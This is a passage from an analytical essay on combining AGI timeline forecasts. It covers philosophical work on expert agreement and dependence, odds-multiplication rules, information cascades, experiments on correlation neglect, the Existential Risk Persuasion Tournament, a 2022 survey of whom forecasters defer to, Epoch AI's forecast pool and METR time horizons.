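If two analysts study the same chart separately and arrive at the same date, a misreading becomes less likely. Their agreement may therefore be informative, even though a cautious pooler gives less credit to forecasts that rest on the same evidence. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether such agreement should make an outsider more confident. Their examples involve gurus, cheating students and determining the sex of chickens, but the same question arises when someone who has four AGI forecasts drawn from one chart receives a fifth.

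### The guru and the followers

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether to side with the larger group. Suppose a guru has followers who believe whatever the guru believes. Counting the followers would plainly be a mistake, and Goldman used Bayes' rule to explain why. Let $H$ be a claim such as "AGI will arrive by 2035", and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for the first and second expert believing it. The two beliefs together multiply the layperson's odds on $H$ by

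$$\frac{P(X,Y\mid H)}{P(X,Y\mid \neg H)} = \frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\neg H)}$$

where $\neg H$ means that $H$ is false. The first fraction on the right is what the first expert's belief is worth alone, and the second is what the other expert adds. A blind follower agrees with the guru whether or not $H$ is true, so the second fraction is 1/1 and changes nothing. The follower need not be slavish, either. Someone who agrees with the guru 80% of the time, regardless of whether the guru is right, contributes 0.8/0.8, which is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

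A second expert's agreement counts only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first expert is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second expert may have separate evidence, like another eyewitness, or may listen to the first expert's reasons, think of objections the first never considered, and find that the reasons hold up against them. The second way requires no new data, so even Goldman's argument allows agreement on shared evidence to confirm something.

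### Followers who choose whom to follow

*When experts disagree* (Coady 2006) rejects Goldman's principle and offers a qualified defence of weighing how many people hold a view. *Desacordo e Deferência a Especialistas* (Alves and Posselt) recounts Coady's example of a weather forecaster with many followers. The followers may know little about the weather but enough about the forecaster's record to judge whether the forecaster is reliable. A stranger who hears them repeat the forecast learns that sensible people trust the forecaster, and so should trust the forecast more.

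Lackey went further in 2013, arguing that a belief can add support even if it rests entirely on an expert's word. People who rely on an expert still assess the expert's reliability for themselves, watch for contrary evidence, and compare what they hear with what they already know. The belief of someone who merely parrots the expert adds no support, but Lackey explains this without a principle about dependence, by saying that such a person isn't forming beliefs rationally and so is not the expert's equal.

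Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, answers with a case in which everyone is careful and rational. Dawn tells a chicken's sex from its head movements, while millions of other people tell it from the chicken's strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. Dawn judges one chicken female, and the millions judge it male. An onlooker should think the two equally likely, because one of the methods has failed on this chicken and nothing indicates which. Even if the millions never met and each discovered the method alone, their verdicts count as one, because anyone who knew how they worked and heard one verdict could have predicted all the others.

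Barnett makes this predictability the test of dependence, and it explains much of what Coady and Lackey noticed. Suppose Chad copies Beth's exam answer, but only after judging that she is reliable. If an onlooker doesn't know whether Chad trusts Beth, the copied answer shows that he does and so gives some support to her answer. If the onlooker already knows that Chad trusts her, the copied answer adds nothing, and his good opinion of her would count just as much if he had missed the exam.

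When a think tank adopts a research group's AGI date, someone pooling forecasts may learn that the think tank trusts the group. That is a reason to give the group's forecast more weight, but not to count the think tank's date as a second forecast. A forecast that averages other published forecasts is similar. Barnett imagines a student who asks three friends for their answers and adopts the most popular one. This student may be the most accurate of the four, but their answer adds nothing for someone who has already seen the other three.

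The case in between, where the second person relies on the first but also checks their answer, matters most for AGI. A real check makes agreement considerably stronger evidence, even without independent work. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad copies her but catches half of her mistakes and never changes a correct answer. If they agree on a yes-or-no question, the probability that they are right is 91%, compared with 83% for Beth's answer alone. It would be 96% if Chad had worked independently and been as accurate as Beth.

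An AGI forecast can come with a detailed technical justification that its author has never tested, so it can be hard to tell whether anyone has checked the evidence. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, urged people to explain how they arrived at their dates. A commenter replied that people who hear technical reasons for a date may believe they are weighing those reasons when they are only using them as an excuse to trust the speaker. Clarke admitted to having often done something like this.

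### Errors in the evidence and errors in reading it

People's opinions can be dependent even if they don't influence one another. In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) use diagrams to trace the causes of opinions. Jurors who never speak to each other may all see the same fingerprints, and sunny weather may put them all in a lenient mood. Even if an observer knows that the defendant is innocent, learning one juror's opinion helps to predict the next, because it gives a clue about the fingerprints or the weather. The opinions become independent only once the observer holds fixed everything that affects more than one juror, leaving private causes such as how well each juror slept.

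The same division applies to forecasting errors. Suppose several analysts read one chart and take its measurements as given. Let $T$ be the true date of AGI. Let $E$ be the error that a flawless reader of the chart would still make, perhaps because the measurements are misleading or the trend is about to break. Let $R_i$ be the further error that analyst $i$ makes in interpreting the chart. The analyst's date is then

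$$x_i = T + E + R_i$$

and the average of $m$ analysts' dates is

$$\bar x = T + E + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R_i$$

If the interpretation errors are independent of each other and of $E$, and centred on zero, the variance of the average's error is

$$\sigma_E^2 + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{m}$$

Adding analysts shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first. With a standard deviation of 6 years for the evidence error and 4 years for the interpretation error, one analyst's date has a standard error of 7.2 years. Averaging ten analysts lowers it to 6.1 years, and no number of analysts can bring it below 6. In the earlier model with one common signal, each forecaster also had private evidence, so someone who saw all the evidence could do better than the common signal allowed. Here the analysts have no private evidence, only their own errors in interpretation, so pooling can at best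 match a perfect reading of the chart.

As in the common-signal model, close agreement can't show whether the chart is sound, because $E$ is the same for every analyst and cancels out of the differences between their dates. An analyst who examines how the researchers made the measurements might discover part of $E$, but that analyst has gathered private evidence and is no longer just a second reader of the chart.

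Analysts can also share a misreading. Barnett describes a teacher who explains some topics badly, so that the students all get the same questions wrong without copying. Analysts who learned forecasting from the same people might all draw a straight line through points that fit a curve better. Each analyst's interpretation error is then $R_i = S + r_i$, where $S is shared and $r_i$ is individual, and adding more analysts with the same training averages out only the $r_i$. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright, 2024) likens ten identical experts, each deciding alone, to one person who checks the same evidence ten times.

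The line between evidence and interpretation isn't always obvious. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) describes two people who look at the same chick and give probabilities of 70% and 90% that it is male. Neither can explain the judgment, and for all they know they are responding to different features of the bird. Two analysts looking at one chart might do the same if one attends to the long-run slope and the other to the last few points.

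### Multiplying the odds

Averaging can never give those two people a probability above 90%. Easwaran and colleagues argue that a higher figure is sometimes right, and they propose a rule that allows it. Someone who gives a claim a probability of $p$, and learns that a peer gives it $q$, should move to

$$\frac{pq}{pq+(1-p)(1-q)}$$

The rule multiplies the two people's odds. Probabilities of 70% and 90% combine into 95%, and two probabilities of 70% combine into 84%. When two people both lean towards a claim, their opinions support each other, and the combined probability is higher than either person's. Easwaran and colleagues call this synergy.

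The rule also has a practical advantage over averaging with each new person one meets, because the order of the meetings doesn't affect the result of multiplication. With averaging, someone at 20% who meets a peer at 40%, and then another at 80%, ends at 55%, but meeting the same two people in the opposite order leads to 45%.

The rule is the independence pool with a prior of 50%, so it is exactly right only for calibrated peers who started from 50% and whose evidence is independent given whether the claim is true. Easwaran and colleagues offer it as a shortcut and don't claim it works in every case. They have in mind peers whose evidence and reasoning probably differ from one's own, and they describe a modified rule for peers who share background knowledge.

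The rule's 50% prior causes problems with AGI dates even when forecasters share no evidence. Like extremizing around 50%, the rule pushes forecasts below 50% lower, even when both forecasters had found reasons to raise them. With more than two possibilities, the rule multiplies the forecasters' probabilities for each one and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose two forecasters both put 30% on AGI before 2035, 40% on 2035 to 2050, and 30% on later dates or never. Multiplying over the three periods gives a 74% chance by 2050, but merging the first two periods before multiplying gives 84%. The answer depends on how the pooler divides the dates, because the rule treats every period as equally likely at the start. The independence pool avoids this problem by stating a prior openly.

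Multiplication works better on opinions about an underlying chance. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains Dietrich's result that multiplying such opinions effectively adds the other person's evidence to one's own. In the paper's illustration, two people see 40 flips of a coin between them, with 5 heads in one person's flips and 15 in the other's. Averaging their distributions for the coin's bias gives a curve with two peaks, while multiplying them gives the single peak that someone who had watched all 40 flips would have.

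This also explains why multiplying the odds for tomorrow's flip gave too high an answer in the earlier example, where two experts each saw one head. Multiplying their distributions for the coin's bias, and only then working out the chance of heads, gives the right answer. Two AGI teams with separate tests would likewise do better to multiply their distributions for the pace of progress before working out a date. But if both experts had watched the same 20 flips and seen 15 heads, multiplying their distributions would count those flips twice, as if they had seen 30 heads in 40, and multiplying something else instead wouldn't fix that.

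### Several analysts and one chart

Whether it is wrong to multiply the odds when analysts share a chart depends on the case, as a small model shows. The claim is that AGI will arrive by 2035, and its prior is 50%. The chart may point the wrong way, and each analyst may independently misread it. In the first case, the data are sound but the inference is hard, so the chart is right 95% of the time and each analyst reads it correctly 70% of the time. In the second, the data are doubtful but the inference is easy, so the chart is right 70% of the time and each analyst reads it correctly 95% of the time.

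In both cases, if one analyst says yes, the probability that the claim is true is 68%. The claim is true if the chart and the reading are both right or both wrong, which gives 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.68. The table shows how the probability changes as more analysts say yes.

| Analysts who all say yes | Hard inference, sound data | Easy inference, doubtful data | Multiplying the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
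| 1 | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| 2 | 81% | 70% | 82% |
| 5 | 94% | 70% | 98% |
| No limit | 95% | 70% | 100% |

When the inference is hard, the second analyst doubles the odds, and multiplying is almost exactly right even though both analysts used identical data. Nearly all of the first analyst's risk of error came from reasoning, and the second would probably not have made the same mistake. Multiplying produces overconfidence only as more analysts join and the small chance of a bad chart starts to matter. If the inference is easy, the second analyst raises the odds by only 9%, and later ones add almost nothing. The second analyst is then close to what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector of the chart.

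Analysts also agree most often when the inference is easy, which is when their agreement provides the least confirmation. Two analysts give the same answer 90% of the time when the inference is easy and 58% of the time when it is hard. A pooler impressed by consistent agreement about a chart may therefore be looking at an easy inference.

AGI forecasting probably includes both kinds of inference. Estimating how much AI will speed up AI research takes many steps, and it is easy to make a mistake in one of them. If a second team built its own model from the same figures and got the same date, the agreement would be informative, provided the figures were good. Extending METR's time horizons along a straight line is much easier. The main doubts are whether the length of software tasks is a good guide to AGI and whether the trend will continue. If ten more analysts extended the same line, they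 would check the arithmetic but would not reduce either doubt.

### Different methods with the same inputs

Different methods that arrive at the same date seem to confirm it better than several readings of one chart. Wright traces this idea to William Whewell, a nineteenth-century philosopher who held that a theory gains support when different classes of facts point to it. Wright adds that people with different skills can catch each other's errors. On a question about unemployment, a macroeconomist, an experimental economist and a sociologist are less likely to all accept a false answer than three macroeconomists from the same central bank. Using a different method can expose the shared misreading $S$, which adding analysts from the same school would never do, but it can't expose an error in the data that all the methods use.

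Agreement can be stronger evidence when those who agree are less independent. Wright examines a purported proof by Dellsén that more independence always makes agreement worth more, and finds that it relies on the assumption that dependent and independent groups are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is true. Dependent groups agree more often overall, so under this assumption all their extra agreement must fall on false claims. If the groups are instead assumed to be equally likely to agree on false claims, the result is reversed.

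Dependence between experts can make their agreement either weaker or stronger evidence. Suppose two independent experts have a 40% chance of both accepting a claim if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. With a prior of 50%, their agreement makes the claim 80% likely. If dependence raises the chance that they both accept a false claim from 10% to 20%, their agreement makes the claim only 67% likely. If it instead raises the chance that they both accept a true claim from 40% to 50%, their agreement makes the claim 83% likely, which is higher than when they were independent. A pooler therefore has to know whether the dependence makes the experts agree on mistakes.

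When two methods share an input, arithmetic can often show what their agreement confirms. Suppose one team estimates from a comparison with the human brain that AGI needs 10,000 times as much computing power as today's largest systems use, and a second team gets the same figure by extrapolating test scores. Both then assume that computing power will grow fourfold each year, and both arrive at about 2033. If it only doubles each year, both methods give about 2040. The date depends on both the figure of 10,000 and the growth rate, but the agreement supports only the figure of 10,000, because the two methods would give the same date whatever growth rate the teams shared.

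A shared input can also make agreement more convincing. Suppose two teams use the same estimate of past growth in computing power, and it is too high. The first team projects that growth forward and gets a date that is too early. The second divides past progress by past growth to find how much progress each doubling of computing power brings, then applies the result to a separate forecast of future computing power. The overestimate makes each doubling look less useful than it was, so the second team's date is too late. An error like this pushes the two dates apart, so if they match, the estimate is probably about right. In Barnett's extreme version, two students are each right five times in six but never wrong on the same question, so they are certain to be right whenever they agree.

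A pooler who has both teams' models can tell which situation applies by changing the shared input and rerunning them. If the dates move together, their agreement is no evidence for that input, and the pooled range has to include the input's full uncertainty. The pooler can't tell from the published dates alone, since two methods can agree on 2033 in either situation.

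## The case for collecting forecasts before forecasters defer to one another

Every pooling rule starts from finished forecasts, and a finished forecast doesn't show how much of it came from other people. Some forecasters therefore want to address double counting earlier, when people make and report their forecasts. If each person gives their own view before hearing anyone else's, and says when they are only repeating someone, the pooler has much less overlap to estimate.

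### Ten people behind everyone's dates

Clarke made this argument about AGI in October 2022. It had become fashionable to ask people for their timelines and to have an answer ready, but Clarke suspected that only a small fraction had made the effort to form their own view. If so, people were probably updating on one another's dates as if each had been reached independently, when everything they knew came from the same ten or so people. Ten was a guess, and Clarke launched a survey to find out whom people deferred to.

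Clarke expected several kinds of harm. People would hold their dates too firmly, like someone who counts one coin flip twice and then barely reacts to the next. A community that kept hearing the same dates might decide it had more or less settled the question. A group whose members mostly talk to each other could drift towards a shared date for no good reason, although Clarke thought it useful for different groups to do serious work on different assumptions. People who never discuss how they defer also never have to check whether their approach makes sense.

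Evan Gaensbauer, replying to Clarke, recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people said AI would very soon reach a certain capability. When Gaensbauer asked why, they answered that smart people they trusted were saying so. A couple of them traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later, so deferring had served these people well. But anyone who treated them as a dozen separate forecasters would have counted Hassabis's judgment a dozen times.

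As a remedy, Clarke proposes that people say whom they are deferring to, and how. One person might say that they spent half an hour putting their own numbers into a published model and got a median of 2030, but don't know the model well enough to accept all its assumptions. Another might say that they have no view of their own and don't know whom to trust. Someone pooling the forecasts could give the first answer a little weight as a variant of the published model, and leave out the second.

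How forecasters defer matters because people use "defer" to mean different things. Suppose someone who gives AGI by 2050 a 90% chance learns that an expert gives it 70%. They could adopt the expert's figure, average the two to get 80%, or multiply the odds to get about 95%. In each case they would say they had taken the expert into account, but multiplying the odds would make them more confident after hearing a lower number.

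### How a cascade starts

Deference can hide evidence even when everyone reasons well. Suppose forecasters take turns answering whether AGI will arrive by 2035, starting from a prior of 50%. Each has one private signal that is right two times in three, hears all the earlier answers, and then publicly says yes or no. A forecaster whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own signal.

| Forecaster | Private signal | Chance of AGI by 2035, given the signal and earlier answers | Public answer |
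|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 67% | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | 80% | Yes |
| 3 | No | 67% | Yes |
| 4 | No | 67% | Yes |
| 5 | No | 67% | Yes |

The third forecaster can infer two yes signals from the first two answers, which make the odds 4 to 1. The third forecaster's own no signal halves the odds to 2 to 1, so the third forecaster still says yes. But this forecaster would have said yes with either signal, so the fourth learns nothing from the answer. The fourth is then in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after that, so under these rules the information cascade never ends.

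Three of the five signals were no, so someone who saw all five would put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 33%, but someone who treated the five answers as separate signals would put it at 97%. A cascade begins as soon as one answer is ahead by two, and with these signals it has a 20% chance of settling on the wrong answer, however many forecasters join. If 11 forecasters had each announced their own signal instead, the majority would be wrong 12% of the time, and with 101 forecasters it would almost never be wrong.

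Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested this with draws from a hidden urn. Each participant saw a private draw, then took a turn publicly predicting which of two urns it came from, and was paid for a correct prediction. When the first predictions agree, the rational choice is to follow them regardless of one's own draw, and cascades formed in most of the rounds where this happened. Anderson and Holt also describe reverse cascades, in which misleading early draws start a run of wrong predictions that continues despite better draws later. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment, added a version that rewarded people for conforming to the others, and also observed substantial cascades. AGI forecasters may likewise conform if they are penalized more for being wrong alone than for being wrong with others.

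Forecasters who publish probabilities reveal more about their own evidence than forecasters who say yes or no. The third forecaster in the table would have published 67%, but would have published 89% after a yes signal, so a careful reader could infer that the signal was no. A complete cascade therefore needs coarse answers, such as "AGI by 2030". But to infer a forecaster's signal from a probability, the reader has to know what the forecaster had already heard and how much weight they gave it, and AGI forecasters rarely report this.

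Partial deference can distort a pool of exact dates too. Suppose ten forecasters publish one after another, and each after the first publishes the midpoint between their private view and the mean of the dates already published. The first forecaster's private view is 2030 and the other nine's is 2040. The second publishes 2035, the third about 2036, and the tenth about 2038. The ten published dates average 2036.5, while the ten private views average 2039. The first forecaster's view gets 35% of the weight in the published average, compared with 10% if all ten views were weighted equally.

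The order of events is what does the damage here. If all ten had written down their impressions first, and then moved towards the group's average together, forecaster $i$ would publish

$$x_i = (1-d)\,s_i + d\,\bar s$$

where $s_i$ is the forecaster's impression, $\bar s$ is the average impression, and $d$ is how far everyone moves. The average of the published dates is still $\bar s$, so the pool keeps its centre at 2039. But the standard deviation of the dates shrinks by a factor of $1-d$. A linear pool of these forecasts would be too narrow if the forecasters hadn't widened their own ranges to allow for the disagreement, and a reader would see more agreement than the private views contained.

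### Repeated information that looks new

The forecasters in a cascade understand how the earlier answers came about, but people often miss an overlap even after a full explanation of it. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased estimate of equal quality. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D.

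In one round, the first group saw four computers' estimates of 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best guess was their average, 7.75. The second group saw computer A's estimate of 12 and the average of that estimate with each of the other three, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6. They could work out the original estimates from these averages, but simply averaging the four messages would give 9.88. This gives A's estimate a weight of 5/8 instead of 1/4, because it makes up all of one message and half of each of the others. The median guess was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

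The two groups' guesses differed significantly in nine of ten rounds, always in the direction that double counting would produce. Enke and Zimmermann report in an appendix that the median participant scored 0.68 with overlapping messages and 0.05 without, on a scale where 0 is the right answer and 1 is complete neglect of the overlap. The mistake cost people almost half of what they would typically have earned for accuracy. Scores bunched near 0 and near 1, so most people either handled the overlap correctly or ignored it.

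The participants knew exactly how the computers produced the messages, and they had to calculate some of the averages themselves before starting. Tripling the payment made them take longer but left the median score at 0.65. They evidently could do the arithmetic, since the bias disappeared with two computers and one average. But that version was very easy, because the average was itself the right answer. When the researchers kept two computers but added more messages built from the same two estimates, the bias returned, even though the necessary arithmetic was no harder.

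Participants double counted much less when their attention was drawn to the overlap. In another version of the experiment, they alternated between overlapping and separate messages, and the instructions told them to watch which kind they were getting. The median score fell to 0.02, but the average fell only from 0.54 to 0.29, so some people still double counted. This is the best experimental support for Clarke's advice, because it suggests that people who know where forecasts overlap, and have a reason to think about it, can often correct for it themselves. However, the participants knew the exact structure of the overlap, while an AGI forecaster who says "I mostly defer to METR" gives readers a much vaguer idea of it.

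Enke and Zimmermann also used real forecasts, asking 151 people to predict German economic growth in 2012 from newspaper articles. One article reported a joint forecast of 0.9% by several research institutes, which it listed by name. Another, from a month earlier, reported that one of those institutes expected 1.3%, a view the joint forecast already included. The median estimate was 0.82% among people who read only about the joint forecast. It was 0.28 points higher among people who read both articles, at about the midpoint of the two published figures. Some readers might have thought that the joint forecast underweighted the institute, but of the 56 people asked about this, only 7 suspected it. Someone who reads an aggregate AGI forecast and then a blog post by one of its contributors could easily count that contributor's view twice in the same way.

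Trading didn't eliminate double counting. When participants traded assets whose value they had to estimate from the same kinds of messages, overlapping messages pushed prices towards the double-counted value in nearly every round. Prices became no more accurate over ten rounds, even though traders learned the true value after each one. A prediction market on AGI may therefore not remove its traders' double counting, although these markets had only eight people each and limited how much each person could trade.

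### Saying what you think before you defer

Most people can change what they report, even if they can't run an experiment to learn where forecasts overlap. MichaelA (2021), in *Independent impressions*, describes an independent impression as what you would believe if you ignored the fact that other people hold their views, but still used their reasons as far as you know them. Your all-things-considered belief also takes account of who disagrees with you and how much you trust them. MichaelA suggests tracking both, being willing to state an impression that experts would dispute, and making clear which of the two you are giving. Decisions should rest on the all-things-considered belief. The idea has had several names, and *independent impression*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Gregory Lewis made the same distinction between "credence by my lights" and "credence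 all things considered".

*Share Impressions Before Credences* shows why it matters to collect forecasts before forecasters defer to one another, using a conversation between two equally good weather forecasters. Aaron thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and says so. Max had thought 80%, but he averages the two and tells Aaron 70%. Aaron then averages 60% and 70% and ends at 65%. If Max had said 80%, Aaron would have reached 70% as well. Aaron's own forecast made up half the weight in Max's 70%, so Aaron unknowingly gave it three quarters of the weight in his final figure.

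Some AI forecasters already try to report their views before deferring to others. In one online discussion of uncertainty about AI timelines, a forecaster put the chance of full automation of AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. The forecaster explained that, to avoid deference cascades, these figures were somewhat closer to a personal view than to an all-things-considered one, and that deferring to others would make the distribution a bit wider and its median later, while also raising the chance of very early arrival. Without that explanation, someone pooling forecasts would take the narrower distribution for the forecaster's full opinion. But a figure that is only "somewhat closer" to a personal view is hard to combine with others, since the person pooling doesn't know how much deference remains in it. It would be better for forecasters to report the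 personal view and the all-things-considered view as separate numbers.

Even a perfectly reported impression can contain shared evidence. Under the definition, people can use one another's reasons, so ten forecasters who separately study METR's measurements, without hearing each other's dates, will share any error in those measurements. Averaging their forecasts can cancel their separate misreadings but not that error, as with the analysts who read one chart.

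Collecting forecasts before forecasters defer to one another also doesn't correct for who becomes a forecaster. One of Clarke's commenters noted that 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, against 16% of all philosophers in the same survey, presumably in part because believers are more likely to choose that specialism. People who expect AGI soon may likewise be more likely to take up forecasting it, so their impressions could lean the same way even if they formed them independently.

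### What forecasters lose by not deferring

The simplest objection is that people can't keep the two beliefs separate. The forecaster who gave the 25% and 50% figures had formed their views by talking to many other people, and found it hard to remove those people's influence. Several people who replied to Clarke and to MichaelA expected the two beliefs to blend over time. Someone who has planned for years around a date they took from others has had time to find reasons for it, and those reasons will feel like their own. Groups can also share a reaction against someone. Another commenter suggested that if nobody in a group takes a prominent AGI sceptic seriously, the sceptic's arguments may push them all towards earlier dates, though none of them would call that deference.

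This limits the value of impressions from people who already know the published dates, which includes nearly everyone who forecasts AGI professionally. The practice should work better for a new question or piece of evidence if the organiser collects answers before anyone publishes. A partly independent impression is still more useful to a pooler than a fully blended forecast, as long as people don't treat it as completely independent.

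A more serious objection is that deference carries information. People who defer often know who has a good record and who has looked closely at a question, and their own impressions leave this out. Suppose a specialist's date for AGI has a standard error of 5 years, nine casual forecasters' impressions have standard errors of 20 years, and all the errors are independent. Averaging the ten impressions equally gives a standard error of 6.0 years, worse than the 5 years they would get if everyone copied the specialist. Weighting the impressions by their precision gives 4.0 years, better than either. Collecting impressions therefore helps when the pooler can judge how much weight to give each one. If the pooler can't, it may be better for the nine forecasters to copy the specialist.

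MichaelA avoids most of this problem by asking for both beliefs. But forming an impression takes time, and someone who has never studied the question may not have one worth collecting. One commenter compared this to taking medicine for a minor ailment on a doctor's advice, when checking the doctor's reasoning would hardly be worth the effort.

### Discussion in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

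Discussion among forecasters can spread private evidence and expose mistakes, as it did for the panels of AI forecasters that exchanged documents. A compromise between allowing discussion and preventing early deference is to record everyone's forecast first, then let them discuss and revise it. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did this in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in various fields. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that participants first submitted forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could resubmit after the discussion. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

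In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar reports how the spread of participants' median estimates changed over the XPT, a forecasting tournament, on two questions. One was how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom was to affirm by a given year that AGI exists, and the other was when an AI system would pass a set of tests.

| Group and question | People answering | Change in standard deviation |
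|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, Bostrom affirms AGI | 27–32 | −42% |
| AI experts, Bostrom affirms AGI | 5 | +207% |
| Superforecasters, date of advanced AI | 32–34 | −38% |
| AI experts, date of advanced AI | 9 | +35% |

The 42% fall in the spread of the superforecasters' forecasts could have come from deference or from shared evidence. By the formula above, the spread would fall by that much if each forecaster moved 42% of the way to the group's average. It could also fall by that much if they exchanged evidence and corrected one another's mistakes, as the organisers hoped. The group would have learned something about AGI only in the second case, so the fall in spread alone doesn't show whether it did.

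The experts' result is much weaker evidence than its size suggests, because only five of them answered. If five experts gave 40%, 45%, 45%, 50% and 50%, and the expert at 40% then moved to 20%, that one change would triple the standard deviation, which is about what a 207% rise means. The rise on the other question, which nine experts answered, was far smaller. Together the two results show that a group can still disagree after months of discussion, but they aren't enough to establish that experts' forecasts generally diverge when they talk.

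There was also no comparison group that spent the same four months following AI news without discussing it, so some of the change may not have come from the discussion. Nobody yet knows whether the narrower forecasts were more accurate. By the end, the superforecasters' median chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050 was 20.5%, and the AI experts' was 46%. The superforecasters had moved closer to one another but were still far from the experts. This pattern fits Clarke's worry about groups that converge internally, but it also fits a real difference in how the two groups judge evidence.

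*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) found minimal convergence of beliefs across the tournament as a whole, even though the organisers offered prizes for persuasive explanations. On the questions that have since resolved, taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved on individual accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The median could not have improved on individual forecasts if all the participants had adopted the same view. However, many of those questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued as before, and AGI may not fit either pattern.

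## How far AGI forecasters rely on the same sources

Clarke guessed that everyone's AGI dates came from about ten people. This matters for every method of pooling because, if Clarke was right, most published forecasts add little as separate sources. Discounting forecasts for overlap would lose information, however, if forecasters mainly use their own evidence. Nobody has mapped the overlap completely, but forecasters reveal some of it when they say whom they trust, list the inputs to their models and thank people for comments on their drafts.

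### Whom people deferred to in 2022

In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people often discuss AI risk, answered Clarke's survey. They ranked the three people or sources they deferred to most on AI timelines. Two answers came up at least twice as often as any other. One was Ajeya Cotra, who had built a well-known model of how much computing power AGI would need, and the other was the respondent's own independent impression. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, well ahead of everyone below them. Giving first choices more points than third choices changed the order a little but left the same names at the top.

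The organisers also grouped people whose views depend on similar assumptions or arguments. They put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's model in one group, Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in another, and Kokotajlo in a separate group. By that grouping, the five people named most often represent about three lines of argument, fewer than Clarke's ten. But many respondents said they relied on their own views, and the full list of names was more varied than at least one early commenter had expected.

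The survey can't establish how common deference was. Anyone could answer it, so the 91 respondents probably weren't representative of those websites' users, let alone of all AGI forecasters. They ranked their sources but didn't say how much weight they gave each one. They also decided for themselves what counted as an independent impression, and another commenter suspected that some preferred not to admit, even to themselves, that they had none. The survey also couldn't detect indirect deference, since someone who named a little-known forecaster may have been getting Cotra's date from that person.

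### What went into Epoch AI's pool

Epoch AI's pool of five judgment-based forecasts dates from around the same time, and it shows how closely connected a short list of respected sources can be. Epoch AI's staff gave them these weights:

| Forecast | Weight | Median | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 2043 | Eight members of a team chosen for strong results on Metaculus and in forecasting contests |
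| Metaculus | 0.23 | 2039 | 314 forecasters on the platform |
| Ajeya Cotra | 0.17 | 2040 | Cotra's own compute model, with updated inputs |
| Holden Karnofsky | 0.12 | 2060 | Several of the models in Epoch AI's review |
| AI Impacts survey | 0.08 | 2059 | 738 machine learning researchers |

Metaculus and a team of eight skilled forecasters, chosen partly for doing well on Metaculus, together had 63% of the weight. The team's forecast was partly independent, because its members could disagree with the Metaculus crowd and answered a question with a different test for AGI. But people who learned to forecast on the same platform probably share habits and reading, and some of the eight may have been among the 314 Metaculus forecasters.

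Cotra's model estimates how much computation AGI would take by comparison with the human brain, a human lifetime of learning or evolution, and then estimates when someone could afford that much. Epoch AI gave the original version half the weight in its separate pool of model-based forecasts, so anyone who used both pools drew on the same model twice. The original had a median of 2052, and Cotra's later personal forecast had a median of 2040. Epoch AI pointed out that how far readers should move in response depended on how much they had trusted the model and whether they had already taken account of the evidence that changed Cotra's mind. A reader who had already moved to an earlier date because of the same AI progress would count that progress again by adopting Cotra's change.

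Karnofsky's forecast drew on several of the reviewed models, including Cotra's. The survey of researchers appeared to be the most independent source, although only 17% of the people invited answered it, and it got the smallest weight. The staff weighted each forecast by how likely they thought it was to be well calibrated, not by how much information it added to the others.

Grouping the sources changes the result moderately. Suppose Metaculus and Samotsvety form one group, Cotra and Karnofsky a second and the survey a third, with equal weights across groups and within them. Averaging log-odds then gives a 51% chance of AGI by 2050, compared with Epoch AI's 57%, and 19% by 2030, compared with 25%. Equal weights for the groups are arbitrary, and someone who trusted Samotsvety most would have reason to object to them. Still, the centre of this pool was fairly robust to overlap. Treating the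 five forecasts as five separate confirmations that AGI was likely this century would have been a bigger mistake than ignoring the overlap when averaging them.

### METR's time horizons

In 2025 and 2026, many forecasters relied instead on a series of measurements by METR, which times skilled people on software tasks and then tests which of those tasks AI systems can do. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Forecasters can extend the trend in time horizons to the level they think would amount to AGI, or to an earlier milestone.

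In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt used the series to judge whether AI progress had sped up. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer run. Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat faster than its historical rate, without very large jumps.

In January 2026, METR released a new version of the series that added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones, and the measured trend became steeper. According to *METR Time Horizons*, horizons were now growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, which suggested a median of three years to AGI even though growth would probably slow.

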